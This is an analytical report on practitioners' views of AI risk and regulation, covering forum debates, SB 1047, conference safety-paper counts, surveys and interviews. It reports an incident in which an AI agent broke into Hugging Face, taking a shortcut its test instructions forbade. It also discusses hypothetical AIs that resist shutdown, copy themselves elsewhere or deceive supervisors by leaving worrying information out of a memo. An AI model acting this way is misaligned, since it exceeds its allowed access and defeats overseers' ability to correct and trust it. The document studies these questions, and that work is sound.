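People choose whether to comment, those with strong feelings comment most, and hardly anyone checks who they are. When Hacker News users discussed the veto of SB 1047 in 2024, one wrote that AI posed no risk beyond overconfident automation. That user claimed to be a researcher in the field, but nobody can confirm it. Another user attacked Anthony Weiner, a former New York congressman, for writing the bill, and others had to point out that Scott Wiener had written it.

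Ranking comments by votes exaggerates small majorities. Suppose 1,000 readers of a thread each vote for every comment they agree with. If 510 of them doubt that AI is dangerous and 490 worry that it is, each sceptical comment gets 510 votes and each worried one gets 490, so sceptical comments fill the top of the page. If 20 sceptics, or 2% of the readers, then change their minds, the worried comments move to the top. Someone who read only the top comments would think the whole forum had changed its mind.

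Moderation also affects what readers see. Hacker News uses software that moves overheated discussions down the front page, and arguments about human extinction tend to be heated. r/MachineLearning has directed posts about artificial general intelligence to another forum, r/singularity, so a lack of talk about extinction on r/MachineLearning may reflect its rules more than its members' opinions. Y Combinator, which runs Hacker News, organised a startups' letter against SB 1047, and Willison lists it among the companies that signed the July 2026 letter defending open-weight models. There is no sign that these positions influence moderation, but the site attracts founders, many of whom build on open-weight models.

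ChatGPT then brought in people who had never followed the field. If worried comments became more common after November 2022, the newcomers may have written them, which would be a composition effect.

On X, the audience for a popular post is almost entirely outside the profession. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew 159 million views. The University College London team drew its sample from 165,226 authors. If each of them had viewed the post ten times, they would account for about 1% of its views.

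### Published studies of online discussion

A careful content analysis could correct for some of these problems, for instance by following the same accounts over several years. Searches of arXiv found no such study of discussions about AI risk or regulation on Hacker News or r/MachineLearning, though one may exist elsewhere. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), which combines text analysis with interviews, describes the body of large-scale research on AI discourse as still relatively small.

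The study closest to this topic is *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (2023), which covers Reddit comments from the months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers used BERTopic, software that groups comments with similar meanings and lists each group's typical words, and then named the groups by hand. Art and creativity accounted for 745 comments and job automation for 581, and self-aware AI was also a prominent topic. The ten largest topics made up only 29% of the discussion. The study compares Reddit forums, but its topic counts do not show whether people who commented on automation welcomed or dreaded it.

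*Analyzing User Perceptions of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Reddit* (2025) sorted 10,733 entries about ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek into seven themes. It also measured sentiment with VADER, a program that scores text by its positive and negative words. The study was not about risk or regulation, and word scores would be a poor way to study either, because a sarcastic sentence such as "Great, another brilliant plan to kill us all" has more positive words than negative ones.

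*Why They Disagree* (2025) used a more promising method, examining what speakers said about AI risk in recorded episodes instead of forum posts. It extracted 1,943 conclusions from 364 speaker-episode pairs. Two language models independently labelled each conclusion by topic and as pessimistic, neutral or optimistic. More than half of the conclusions (1,047) belonged to two or three topics each. One speaker said current risks came from unreliable systems and human misuse, not from systems being too capable. The study classified this as optimistic about extinction and pessimistic about reliability. Sorting posts into "worried" and "unworried" would put that speaker in only one of the two groups.

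Without such a study of the forums, individual discussions can illustrate which arguments people used, but not how common each argument was. The examples below from 2023 come mostly from a mailing list, newsletters, blogs and a post on X, while many of the later ones come from Hacker News, so differences between the years may be due to the change in sources. None of the examples comes from r/MachineLearning.

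### The pause letter, March 2023

A post titled *Open letter urging to pause AI* appeared on a mailing list hosted by the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web. The poster argued that when hundreds of experts and industry leaders raise the alarm, it is time to stop and reflect. The poster also said that AI would affect education, industry and everyday life, and credited some science fiction writers with foreseeing the danger.

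An appeal to experts doesn't persuade people who already trust experts on the other side. Andrew Ng wrote in his newsletter piece *Time to push back on AI pessimism* that most of the AI community was building systems that helped people, while "AI doomsayers" had stoked fear with unlikely scenarios. He and Yann LeCun had just held a public conversation about why the pause was a bad idea.

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, questioned the signatories in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*. He asked whether the same reasoning would have stopped the printing press or the radio, why the pause should last six months instead of six weeks or six years, and how anyone would know when it was safe to resume. He also asked whether the signatories had been ridiculing GPT as an unimpressive "stochastic parrot" until about a week earlier.

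The third question is the hardest for supporters to answer, because the letter included no test for when to end the pause. The last is easier, because a system's unreliability can itself cause harm. Several signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed feared this kind of harm.

### Altman's call for licences, May 2023

Seven weeks later, on 16 May, Sam Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee (Digital Watch, *Oversight of AI*, 2023). He proposed in writing that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities" (Vice, *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI 'Licenses'*). He wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licences.

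*Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*, a forum post, gives more details of Altman's licensing plan. A model would have to pass specific safety tests before deployment, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Independent auditors would check compliance. Altman said the licences were meant for future systems approaching general intelligence, not for what models could do in 2023.

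Supporters of licensing could argue that a government should be able to stop a dangerous model before its release, since suing the company after a disaster might be too late. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* notes that Gary Marcus, who testified at the same hearing, also favoured licensing. Marcus often criticised OpenAI and had no leading model of his own to protect.

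Others were suspicious of the proposal. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wrote on X that licences for training models would "further concentrate power in the hands of a few", a post quoted in Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat*. Hugging Face hosts other people's models, so it would lose business if fewer people could train them.

### The regulatory capture argument

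Regulatory capture originally meant that an industry had gained control of the agency supposed to regulate it. In arguments about AI, people usually use the term for a strategy in which the leading companies exaggerate the danger of their products so that frightened governments impose expensive rules that shut out smaller rivals.

The economist Joshua Gans explains in *The thing about AI I am worried about* how a licence could do this. Startups need investors. If a successful product will later need a licence, those investors face delays, extra costs and the risk of refusal under criteria that established companies helped to write. Some will therefore not invest.

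Suppose a startup would cost $8 million to build and has a 10% chance of being worth $100 million. Its expected value is $10 million, so investors expect to gain $2 million. Now suppose a licence costs $1 million and the regulator refuses one application in five, after the investors have spent their money. The expected value falls to $8 million and the cost rises to $9 million, so nobody invests. An established company also pays $1 million for its licence. But if the startup's success would have cost the established company $50 million in lost business, the licence rule removes a 10% chance of that loss, which is worth $5 million, and leaves the company $4 million better off.

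Some features of Altman's proposal fit this theory. Companies rarely ask for regulation of their own products, as Gans points out. When a senator asked whether anyone would be qualified to administer the rules, Altman offered to send recommendations. The investor Marc Andreessen warned in June 2023 of chief executives who would profit from a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", according to Fortune (2023).

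There are several replies to the argument that regulation would keep small companies out. Altman told the senators that he did not want to slow down small startups or open-source projects, but said they would still have to "comply with things". A high threshold for regulation would exempt most of them. In a Hacker News discussion of AI lobbying, one user argued that large companies hardly need regulation to keep small ones out, because training a leading model is already so expensive. The critics also have interests of their own. Fortune observed that investors like Andreessen may profit if the startups they back can challenge the leading companies.

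The main reply is that a company can profit from a true warning. In the example above, the established company gains $4 million whether or not AI is dangerous. A commercial motive is a good reason to look for other evidence, but it does not show that the warning is false. The theory also doesn't explain warnings from people without that motive, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google before signing the extinction statement.

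Companies' later actions are a better test. If Altman had wanted binding rules to shut out rivals, one would expect him to have kept asking for them. Fortune (2025) reported that references to AI safety were notably absent when he testified to the Senate again in May 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, described him as opposing all meaningful regulation. OpenAI had already fought SB 1047 by then, and it later worked to weaken proposals for mandatory outside audits.

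The reversal counts against the claim that OpenAI consistently wanted strict rules. Defenders of the theory can answer that OpenAI's rivals had changed. By 2025 the most serious were large companies, which could easily afford a licence, and Chinese developers, whom an American regulator could not shut out. Defenders can also say that Altman gained goodwill in 2023 by proposing a law he never expected to pass. Both explanations are possible, but the theory can't be tested if support for regulation and opposition to it both count as signs of the same plot.

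### SB 1047 as a test of the argument

Opponents of SB 1047 called it regulatory capture, even though it put nearly all the duties on developers who spent more than $100 million on training. That made it an odd choice for a company seeking protection from startups. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Sb 1047 should be done, if at all, only at the federal*, one user called the bill an attempt at capture by Anthropic and was glad that the other companies were pushing back. The user thus conceded that most of the supposed beneficiaries opposed the bill, and Anthropic itself gave it only late and qualified support.

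The same user argued that the bill would make an AI's developer liable if the AI made an attack on a government database 1% easier. This was probably wrong, because the bill covered only catastrophes that the developer's model had caused or "materially enabled".

On Hacker News, the discussion after the veto included these exchanges:

| Argument against the bill | Reply |
|---|---|
| It would protect the market leaders from free, open models. | OpenAI, Google and Meta led the opposition to it. |
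| It would raise new barriers for startups. | Hardly any startup spends $100 million on training a model. |
| A fixed limit on computing power would soon look absurdly low. | A model also had to pass the cost threshold. |
| A small model connected to a nuclear reactor is more dangerous than a huge one connected to nothing. | A future model may act on its own, or give someone instructions for a weapon. |
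| Talk of catastrophe is science fiction. | People who said so had also been wrong about how far scaling would go. |

One user gave an explanation for the companies' opposition that is partly consistent with the capture theory. Facebook and Google also opposed the European Union's privacy law, even though it increased their market share, because it shrank the whole market. A company may prefer a smaller share of a larger market. If so, a company's opposition to a bill does not prove that the bill would hurt it more than its competitors.

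Several participants quoted the bill's definitions, which settled some of the disputes. Discussion on X was apparently less careful. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* describes, with some exaggeration, people there saying the bill would ban open-source AI, then all AI, then most other technology. The blog's author was sceptical of the bill at first, but changed his mind after Mowshowitz read the text closely and concluded that people had misrepresented it.

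Founders more reasonably feared that the California bill could hurt startups it didn't directly apply to. Many startups use open-weight models because they can't afford to train their own. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* describes Wiener facing a sceptical crowd at Y Combinator's headquarters. Wiener told them that he supported open source.

### The events of summer 2026

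In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and practitioners had a detailed technical record of the incident to debate. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) described it as science fiction that had happened. But the security specialist Thomas Ptacek thought an open-weight model from 2025 could have done the same with suitable tools, and that people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's test environments were more secure. Another developer, Martin Alderson, asked in a headline whether it was the first runaway AI agent or "a very bad marketing stunt".

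Hacker News users disagreed along similar lines when Hugging Face published its account of the attack. The agent had taken about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Some users saw this as crude hacking against poorly defended systems, and one suspected that OpenAI had staged the attack. Others replied that it looked easy only in hindsight and that no agent could have done it a year earlier. Some were disturbed that the model had taken a shortcut even though the test's instructions ruled shortcuts out, and they wondered how they could trust it with ordinary work.

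In a Hacker News comment in August, Willison suggested that the model's training was the cause. OpenAI had apparently been training it at the time by rewarding it for reaching goals by whatever means worked. Developers usually add safety behaviour later, so nothing would have held the model back. He said he had little practical knowledge of such training and invited corrections.

Several users on both sides accused OpenAI of negligence. People who think AI is overrated can reach that conclusion as easily as people who fear extinction, and it can lead either group to support rules on how companies test their models. The incident therefore gave sceptics a reason to support regulation that the open letters of 2023 had not given them.

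*Pacing the Frontier*, the statement by company employees, drew mixed reactions a week after OpenAI's disclosure. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz called it the most important open letter in years. On Hacker News, one user complained that others were dismissing the signatories as selfish instead of discussing which agreements could work and how to enforce them.

One of the sceptics' two claims about hype there was that language models were reaching diminishing returns far short of general intelligence, so there was nothing to slow down. Later events have weakened this claim. In September OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Nathan Lambert (2026) counts this among the events that raised the stakes that year in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*.

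The other claim was that employees with shares could become rich if the public believed their product was powerful enough to be dangerous, whereas the physicists who built the atomic bomb had no shares in it. Other users answered that novelists and game designers had never warned that their own work might destroy society, so a warning from a technology's builders deserved more attention than the usual panic about new inventions.

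The most technical dispute was over biological weapons. One side argued that a language model could help amateur biologists as it already helped amateur hackers. The other replied that a hacker can fail without being harmed, while a mistake with a lethal virus can kill the person who makes it. One user cited an American experiment of the 1960s in which three young physicists with no weapons experience designed a nuclear bomb in a little over two years. The user concluded that governments should control materials and equipment because they cannot control knowledge. The example supports controls on materials, but it doesn't show that knowledge was never an obstacle, since the three were trained physicists and still needed two years.

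Coxon's resignation in September took the argument far beyond these circles. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, noted that others had said much the same before Coxon. Lambert argued that people had been warning about AI risk for years with little effect, and that the summer's events had made the public more receptive. He added that fear is the simplest story to tell, and that the views that reached the public included some of the most extreme.

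Some technical readers became angrier at the companies without accepting the forecast. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalled a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, thought people should take the warnings seriously. But he accepted that people could reasonably accuse AI companies of marketing, shifting blame and seeking regulatory capture, and he understood why most people had dismissed the danger as fantasy.

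### "Doomers" and "accelerationists"

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that grew up on X in 2022. Its supporters believe people should develop technology, especially AI, as fast as possible. They call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists, or "doomers", people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. The press soon adopted these words. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) cites an Atlantic article on "AI doomerism" from June 2023 and a TechCrunch guide to accelerationists, doomers and decels from that November.

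During the 2024 fight over SB 1047, From the New World's *Block SB 1047* called the Center for AI Safety, a sponsor of the bill, a "doomersayer non-profit" and an "extremist organization" that thinks AI research will probably lead to human extinction. The center's statement on extinction says only that reducing the risk should be a priority, which is compatible with thinking extinction unlikely. The other side also uses insults. After the Hugging Face break-in, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* used a word normally applied to people who reject settled facts.

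By 2026, labels such as "doomer" and "decelerationist" no longer matched the original camps. Accelerationists had been among the strongest defenders of open-weight models. But ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's Dean Ball called releasing such models inherently decelerationist, because he expected it to end with governments supplying AI as public infrastructure. Later that month he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, whose critics were calling its supporters doomers.

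The labels may have hardened opinions. An engineer who has mocked doomers for years will be embarrassed to admit that one of their arguments is good, and a worried engineer may keep quiet to avoid being called a doomer. The labels also conflate the question of how dangerous AI is with the question of what governments should do about it. Neither label fits the respondents in Field's survey who thought that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks but also that these risks are generally overstated.

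But people may equally have picked up the labels because they already disagreed. To tell which came first, a researcher would have to follow the same users starting before 2023 and compare those who adopted the labels with similar users who did not. Much of the data already exists, because Hacker News and Reddit keep years of comments under the same usernames.

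## Debates and programme changes at machine learning conferences

Unlike most forum users, speakers at machine learning conferences use their real names, and most are practitioners. Organisers and reviewers choose the programme, so it shows which subjects the profession treats as serious research. AI safety accounted for about 0.5% of the papers at leading conferences in 2020 and more than 6% in 2025. However, papers and talks directly about catastrophe are still rare, and much of the growth could have happened without anyone becoming more worried.

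### The impact statements of 2020

In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to describe how their work might benefit or harm society. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) explains how the organisers enforced this. Reviewers could flag a paper on ethical grounds, and if its technical reviews were strong, the organisers passed it to ethics advisers. Of the 13 papers the advisers saw, NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their impact statement or removed a problematic dataset. The rule stopped very little research, since NeurIPS accepted about 1,900 papers that year.

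Authors had limited official guidance on writing broader impact statements, according to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad, 2020) surveyed researchers about the requirement in order to suggest improvements. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) analysed the statements from all the 2020 papers and found that authors tended to write more about benefits than harms, and often mentioned privacy, fairness, robustness and safety. The statements are weak evidence of what researchers feared, because authors had to write something and had no reason to alarm their reviewers. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist that includes a question about harm to society.

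### Workshops, position papers and invited talks

In December 2022, NeurIPS hosted a workshop on machine learning safety, a day of talks and papers held alongside the main conference. It took place within two weeks of ChatGPT's release, so its organisers had planned it before the chatbot appeared.

A small group of enthusiasts can get a workshop accepted, so the number of workshops on a subject does not directly measure interest in it. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of the 477 proposals for its 2026 workshops. Each proposal could have at most eight organisers and had at least two reviewers. The conference also aimed for a balance between research areas, which affects how many workshops each subject gets.

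Ordinary conference papers report a new method, proof or experiment, which leaves little room for arguing about whether AI is dangerous or how to regulate it. In 2024 ICML opened a track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. In one of the first, Vincent Conitzer and others argued that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences, when people give an AI system conflicting feedback. NeurIPS has also called for position papers for its 2026 conference. Such tracks give practitioners a place to argue about risk, but they do not show which side has more support, because they can accept papers on opposing sides.

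NeurIPS (2025) announced six invited talks for its 2025 conference. Each had a single speaker, so none was a debate, and none was mainly about extinction. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci came closest, but she argued that a focus on superintelligence misses more immediate dangers, and warned that "Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence" could cause chaos long before general intelligence arrived, if it ever did.

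Safety specialists appeared in less prominent parts of the same NeurIPS programme. *Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Gordon and colleagues, 2025), a two-and-a-half-hour tutorial, included 20 minutes for Yoshua Bengio's safety argument and a half-hour panel. The Center for AI Safety and the UK AI Security Institute organised a half-hour panel on the safety of AI agents, which NeurIPS listed as an evening social event with drinks.

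ICML (2026) listed AI safety and ethics among the fields of its six invited speakers for 2026. NeurIPS 2026 opens in Sydney on 6 December, according to NeurIPS's *The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems* (2026), so any debates there had not yet taken place as of 5 December.

In April 2026, ICLR hosted a workshop on recursive self-improvement in Rio de Janeiro. The organisers described self-improvement on the workshop's ICLR page as moving "from thought experiments to deployed AI systems". They wanted to discuss how to build powerful and reliable self-improving systems and how to govern them. ICLR's *Accepted Papers* lists 110 papers, including one on automated AI research and one on whether language models can discover scaling laws.

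In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 20 of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. At this workshop, which the paper mistakenly places at ICML, such automation was mainly an engineering goal. The programme therefore shows that practitioners now take the idea seriously, without showing that they fear it.

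### The share of papers about safety

Two teams have used language models to count safety papers. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, analysed 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences, seven on machine learning or language and three on ethics. They defined AI safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They used a model to sort the papers, by title and abstract, into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. They then used it to recheck the 3,172 papers classed as safety and dropped 990 in which safety was only a side issue.

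*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applied a similar method to 55,794 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The table shows safety papers as a share of all accepted papers. A dash marks a year for which the post gives no figure.

| Year | LessWrong post, three conferences | Silva and Oduro, ten conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | – |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
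| 2021 | 0.7% | – |
| 2022 | 1.0% | – |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | – |

The share almost tripled between 2023 and 2024 in both counts. The teams' sympathies are unlikely to explain this. Silva and Oduro criticise the AI safety movement for ignoring harm to Black people, while the LessWrong post was written to help people choose the most useful safety research. But the two counts cover many of the same papers, and both teams used DeepSeek's AI models, which may have made the same mistakes each time.

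Silva and Oduro checked their model's labels against those of a model from a different family. The two models agreed on 98% of the decisions about which papers to keep after the first reading and 85% of the decisions in the second, though much of the agreement in the second could be due to chance. One of the researchers then judged 131 labels on which the models disagreed, and agreed with the original model on 96. Individual labels are therefore fairly unreliable in borderline cases, but such errors could hardly produce a thirteenfold rise. The model labelled only 0.5% of the 2020 papers as safety research, so it rarely mislabelled ordinary papers as safety research that year. It could have done so more often as words like "alignment" became more common.

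The rate of growth depends heavily on how AI safety is defined. ETO's *AI safety*, a page from a research group at Georgetown University, counts 11,829 English-language articles with an American author between 2019 and 2024, and reports 66% growth over that period. In the LessWrong count, safety papers rose from 9 to 370 in the same years. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a study of collaboration between safety and ethics researchers, also used a wider definition than Silva and Oduro, including robustness and explainability.

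Most of the new papers are not directly about catastrophe. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about scheming and deception, control of untrustworthy models, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. In the LessWrong count, the same four topics make up 101 papers, or 4.3%. Silva and Oduro go too far in concluding that catastrophic risk is almost absent from the research, because someone may study interpretability to detect a model that deceives its makers without saying so in the abstract.

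### Funding, jobs and conviction

A researcher can write a safety paper without being worried about AI. Before 2022 there were few chatbots to attack, but hundreds of millions of people now use AI products, and the companies that make these products want them to follow instructions and resist abuse. Frontier companies also hire people to do interpretability and alignment training, so doctoral students who want those jobs have a good reason to publish on these topics. Both counts cover accepted papers, not submissions, so they also reflect reviewers' tastes.

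Money from organisations devoted to safety does not explain most of the growth. The LessWrong post searched the safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. The largest philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy, appeared in the acknowledgements of 120 papers. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to something on the list, compared with 150 of the 954 that could be retrieved for 2026. Without the linked papers, safety's share still rises from about 0.1% in 2019 to at least 6.7% in 2026. The post estimates that its search missed about 10% of affiliations, which is too few to change this conclusion.

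Most of the growth therefore came from researchers outside organisations dedicated to promoting safety work. The search did not measure their motives. Some may have become worried, while others may have followed ordinary grants, job prospects or fashion.

The timing also suggests that the number of safety papers is a poor guide to researchers' opinions. In ESPAI, nearly all of the rise in support for safety research came before ChatGPT, when safety papers still made up 1% or less of the total. The number of safety papers rose sharply only in 2024. A survey asking researchers why they moved into the field would help show whether they did so out of conviction or for career reasons.

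### The Munk Debate

The best-known public debate on extinction took place outside the conferences, in a Toronto concert hall on 22 June 2023. Bengio and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute debated Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute. The motion in Munk Debates' *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) was "be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat".

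Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed. Munk Debates (2023) reported that 3% had changed their opinions by the end, which would leave 64% in favour. The technology blog Global Nerdy reported a 4% gain for the opponents. LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the motion, won because the debate is decided by which side gains votes, although most of the audience still disagreed with them.

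The debate between experts hardly changed the balance of opinion in the hall, but the totals show only the net change. If 10% of the audience had moved against the motion and 7% in favour, the result would also have been a change of three points, though 17% would have changed their minds. More importantly, the audience were members of the public who had chosen to attend, so the result does not show how practitioners would have voted.

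### The AAAI survey

In 2024 and 2025, AAAI president Francesca Rossi led a panel of 24 experienced researchers who wrote a report on the future of the field. AAAI also surveyed its community and received 475 responses (AAAI, 2025). About 67% of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Around a fifth were students, and 53% of respondents were in North America.

The most quoted result is that 76% doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* describes this as 76% of all 475 respondents, which is probably wrong because people could choose which of the report's 17 topics to answer questions about. Only 36% answered the questions on exaggerated claims about AI, according to the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% is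 a share of about 170 people and has a margin of error of around 6 points. That is still a clear majority, but people who chose this topic may hold different views from those who skipped it.

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* also reports that 70% of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, and 82% thought that any AGI developed by a private company should be under public control. If the same people answered both questions, at least 52% held both views, so opposing a pause was compatible with wanting a great deal of government involvement.

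A similarly small group apparently answered the questions on ethics and safety, since nearly all the percentages correspond to whole numbers of people out of 160. Of these respondents, 61% supported regulation as a way of making AI safer, compared with 74% for education and 72% for technical research. When asked about pressing ethical problems, respondents chose misinformation most often (75%).

The report's chapter on ethics and safety, led by Conitzer and Stuart Russell, attributes the profession's long silence about catastrophe to a history of repeatedly promising too much and then losing funding. AI researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future, and many machine learning researchers even avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence". Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom took up the subject instead. Conitzer and Russell note that a good number of leading academics have recently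 broken this habit by signing statements such as the pause letter. If this explanation is right, the new position papers and panels may partly reflect older fears that researchers now feel free to express.

### Whether current systems are too limited to be dangerous

Many sceptics infer from the limits of current AI that grave danger is far off. They argue that a system would have to plan over long periods, learn from experience and understand the physical world to escape human control. In their view, current systems do these things badly, and larger versions will not do much better. They therefore think it is too early to worry about extinction, and that research and regulation should deal with the harms that AI already causes.

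Prominent researchers have defended parts of this argument. In June 2023, LeCun called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). The AAAI panel listed weaknesses in long-term planning, continuous learning, memory and causal reasoning (The Decoder). Brookings cites a test in which an OpenAI model made up answers about 37% of the time. At NeurIPS in 2025, Yejin Choi spoke of the "jagged intelligence" of the best models, and Melanie Mitchell said that systems that beat people on benchmarks still struggle with real-world tasks in ways that people do not.

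One reply is that a system can do great harm without general intelligence. AAAI gives the example of software that researchers built to avoid toxic molecules. It produced highly toxic ones once they reversed a sign in its instructions. This example is a good reason to worry about misuse, as Tufekci did, but it does not show that AI could escape human control.

Another reply is that unreliable systems can succeed by trying again. Suppose an AI agent has a 1% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt and faces no penalty for failing. After 300 independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A defender who shuts the agent out after ten attempts reduces that chance to about 10%. How much unreliability protects people therefore depends on whether anyone notices the failures in time.

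In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face even though most of its actions failed, so a high error rate is no longer a convincing reason to regard an agent as harmless.

Sceptics also tend to treat the limits as lasting, although their colleagues are working to remove them. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told the NeurIPS audience that AI needed agents that learn continually, build models of the world and plan. If researchers build such agents, they will remove several of the weaknesses on the AAAI panel's list. Conitzer and Russell say that five years earlier most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of steering a leading AI system with plain English.

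AI's results in 2026 have made much of the argument from weak reasoning outdated. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September required long and original mathematical work that sceptics had thought far beyond language models. It doesn't strictly refute the 76%, because they were asked about AGI and about scaling alone, and companies have also trained models to reason in steps and act as agents. But whether new abilities come from larger models or better training matters little for judging the danger.

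Sceptics can still reasonably argue that success in mathematics and hacking is weaker evidence that an AI system could run a laboratory or deceive a government over several years. It would probably need abilities like these to take lasting control from people. A computer can check a proof, and a hacker knows at once whether a password works, so an AI system can make thousands of attempts and keep what succeeds. Running a laboratory or deceiving a government gives slower and less certain feedback, and mistakes are harder to undo.

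## Interviews and tests of which arguments persuade

A few researchers have presented arguments about AI risk to practitioners and asked for their reactions. This tests more directly whether the arguments change minds, which conference papers and forum posts rarely record. In 97 interviews in 2022, more than half of the interviewees accepted the main arguments at some point, though many of them also objected. In a later randomised test, a short text made no clear difference to practitioners' beliefs.

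### Gates's interviews

Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, about nine months before ChatGPT appeared. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, 92 of them came from a random selection of 2021 NeurIPS and ICML submissions and five from outside recommendations. In *Risks from advanced AI*, a talk about the project, Gates (2022) says the invitation did not mention risks from advanced AI, because that could have biased the sample.

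The interviewees were still an unusual group. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors replied, and that those who did tended to be sociable people who had time, wanted to help or wanted the payment. About two thirds of the interviewees worked only at universities, 38 were doctoral students, and the median age was around 30. The interviews therefore mostly show how young academics respond to a friendly stranger's arguments in a conversation of 40 to 60 minutes.

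Gates asked when AI would have the general abilities of, say, a chief executive, and then presented two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. For example, a company might tell an AI chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting anyone, but nobody knows how to express "exploiting" mathematically.

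The second argument relies on instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents with almost any final goal to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, acquiring resources and improving themselves. Stuart Russell's example is a robot that has to fetch coffee. Even without a survival instinct, it has a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is "dead". The interviews used the example of a hypothetical AI chief executive that noticed people might shut it down, so it sent them a memo that left out the worrying information.

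Of the 95 people who responded to the first argument, 55 at some point called it valid and 58 at some point called it invalid. At least 18 people did both, perhaps because they changed their minds or accepted only part of the claim. Although 58% accepted the argument at some point, at most 39% accepted it without ever rejecting it. Reactions to the second argument were similar, with 55 of 91 people calling it valid at some point and 51 calling it invalid.

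The table lists common objections, with the replies that Gates gave in the interviews or the talk.

| Objection | Gates's reply |
|---|---|
| Developers will solve the problem in the normal course of progress. | Companies may not have enough incentive to do so. |
| People don't share one another's goals either. | Most people have little power, and they resemble one another far more than an AI would resemble them. |
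| Developers will test systems and fix any faults. | A system that resists being switched off may give them only one chance. |
| Someone can always switch the AI off. | A system that reasons as well as a person could foresee this and copy itself elsewhere first. |
| People or other AI systems will supervise it. | Oversight is important, but a cleverer system could deceive its supervisor. |
| It is too early to design safeguards for unknown systems. | This is reasonable if such systems are centuries away, but they may be only 10 to 40 years away. |

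Several of these replies depend on an AI already being able to plan and deceive at least as well as a person, which many sceptics doubted. Gates conceded that no system in 2022 behaved this way. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is a later example of agents gaining access as a step towards another goal, but not of agents resisting a shutdown.

Seventeen interviewees thought misuse was a bigger problem than an AI with the wrong goals, and 11 thought AGI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. Russia invaded Ukraine while the interviews were being conducted, which may have influenced the second group. Only 28 interviewees discussed policy. Their most common remark, made by 11, was that policymakers don't know enough about AI.

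### Whether the interviews changed minds

In late July 2022, Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These figures are high for a single conversation, but the question did not cover how people's beliefs had changed.

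About 45% of those who had accepted the first argument reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the others. Some sceptics may have changed their minds after thinking it over, and others may simply have found the conversation interesting. Google's language model PaLM and DeepMind's multi-purpose model Gato came out between the interviews and the follow-up, so interviewees may have attributed a change of view to the interview when it had more to do with the new models.

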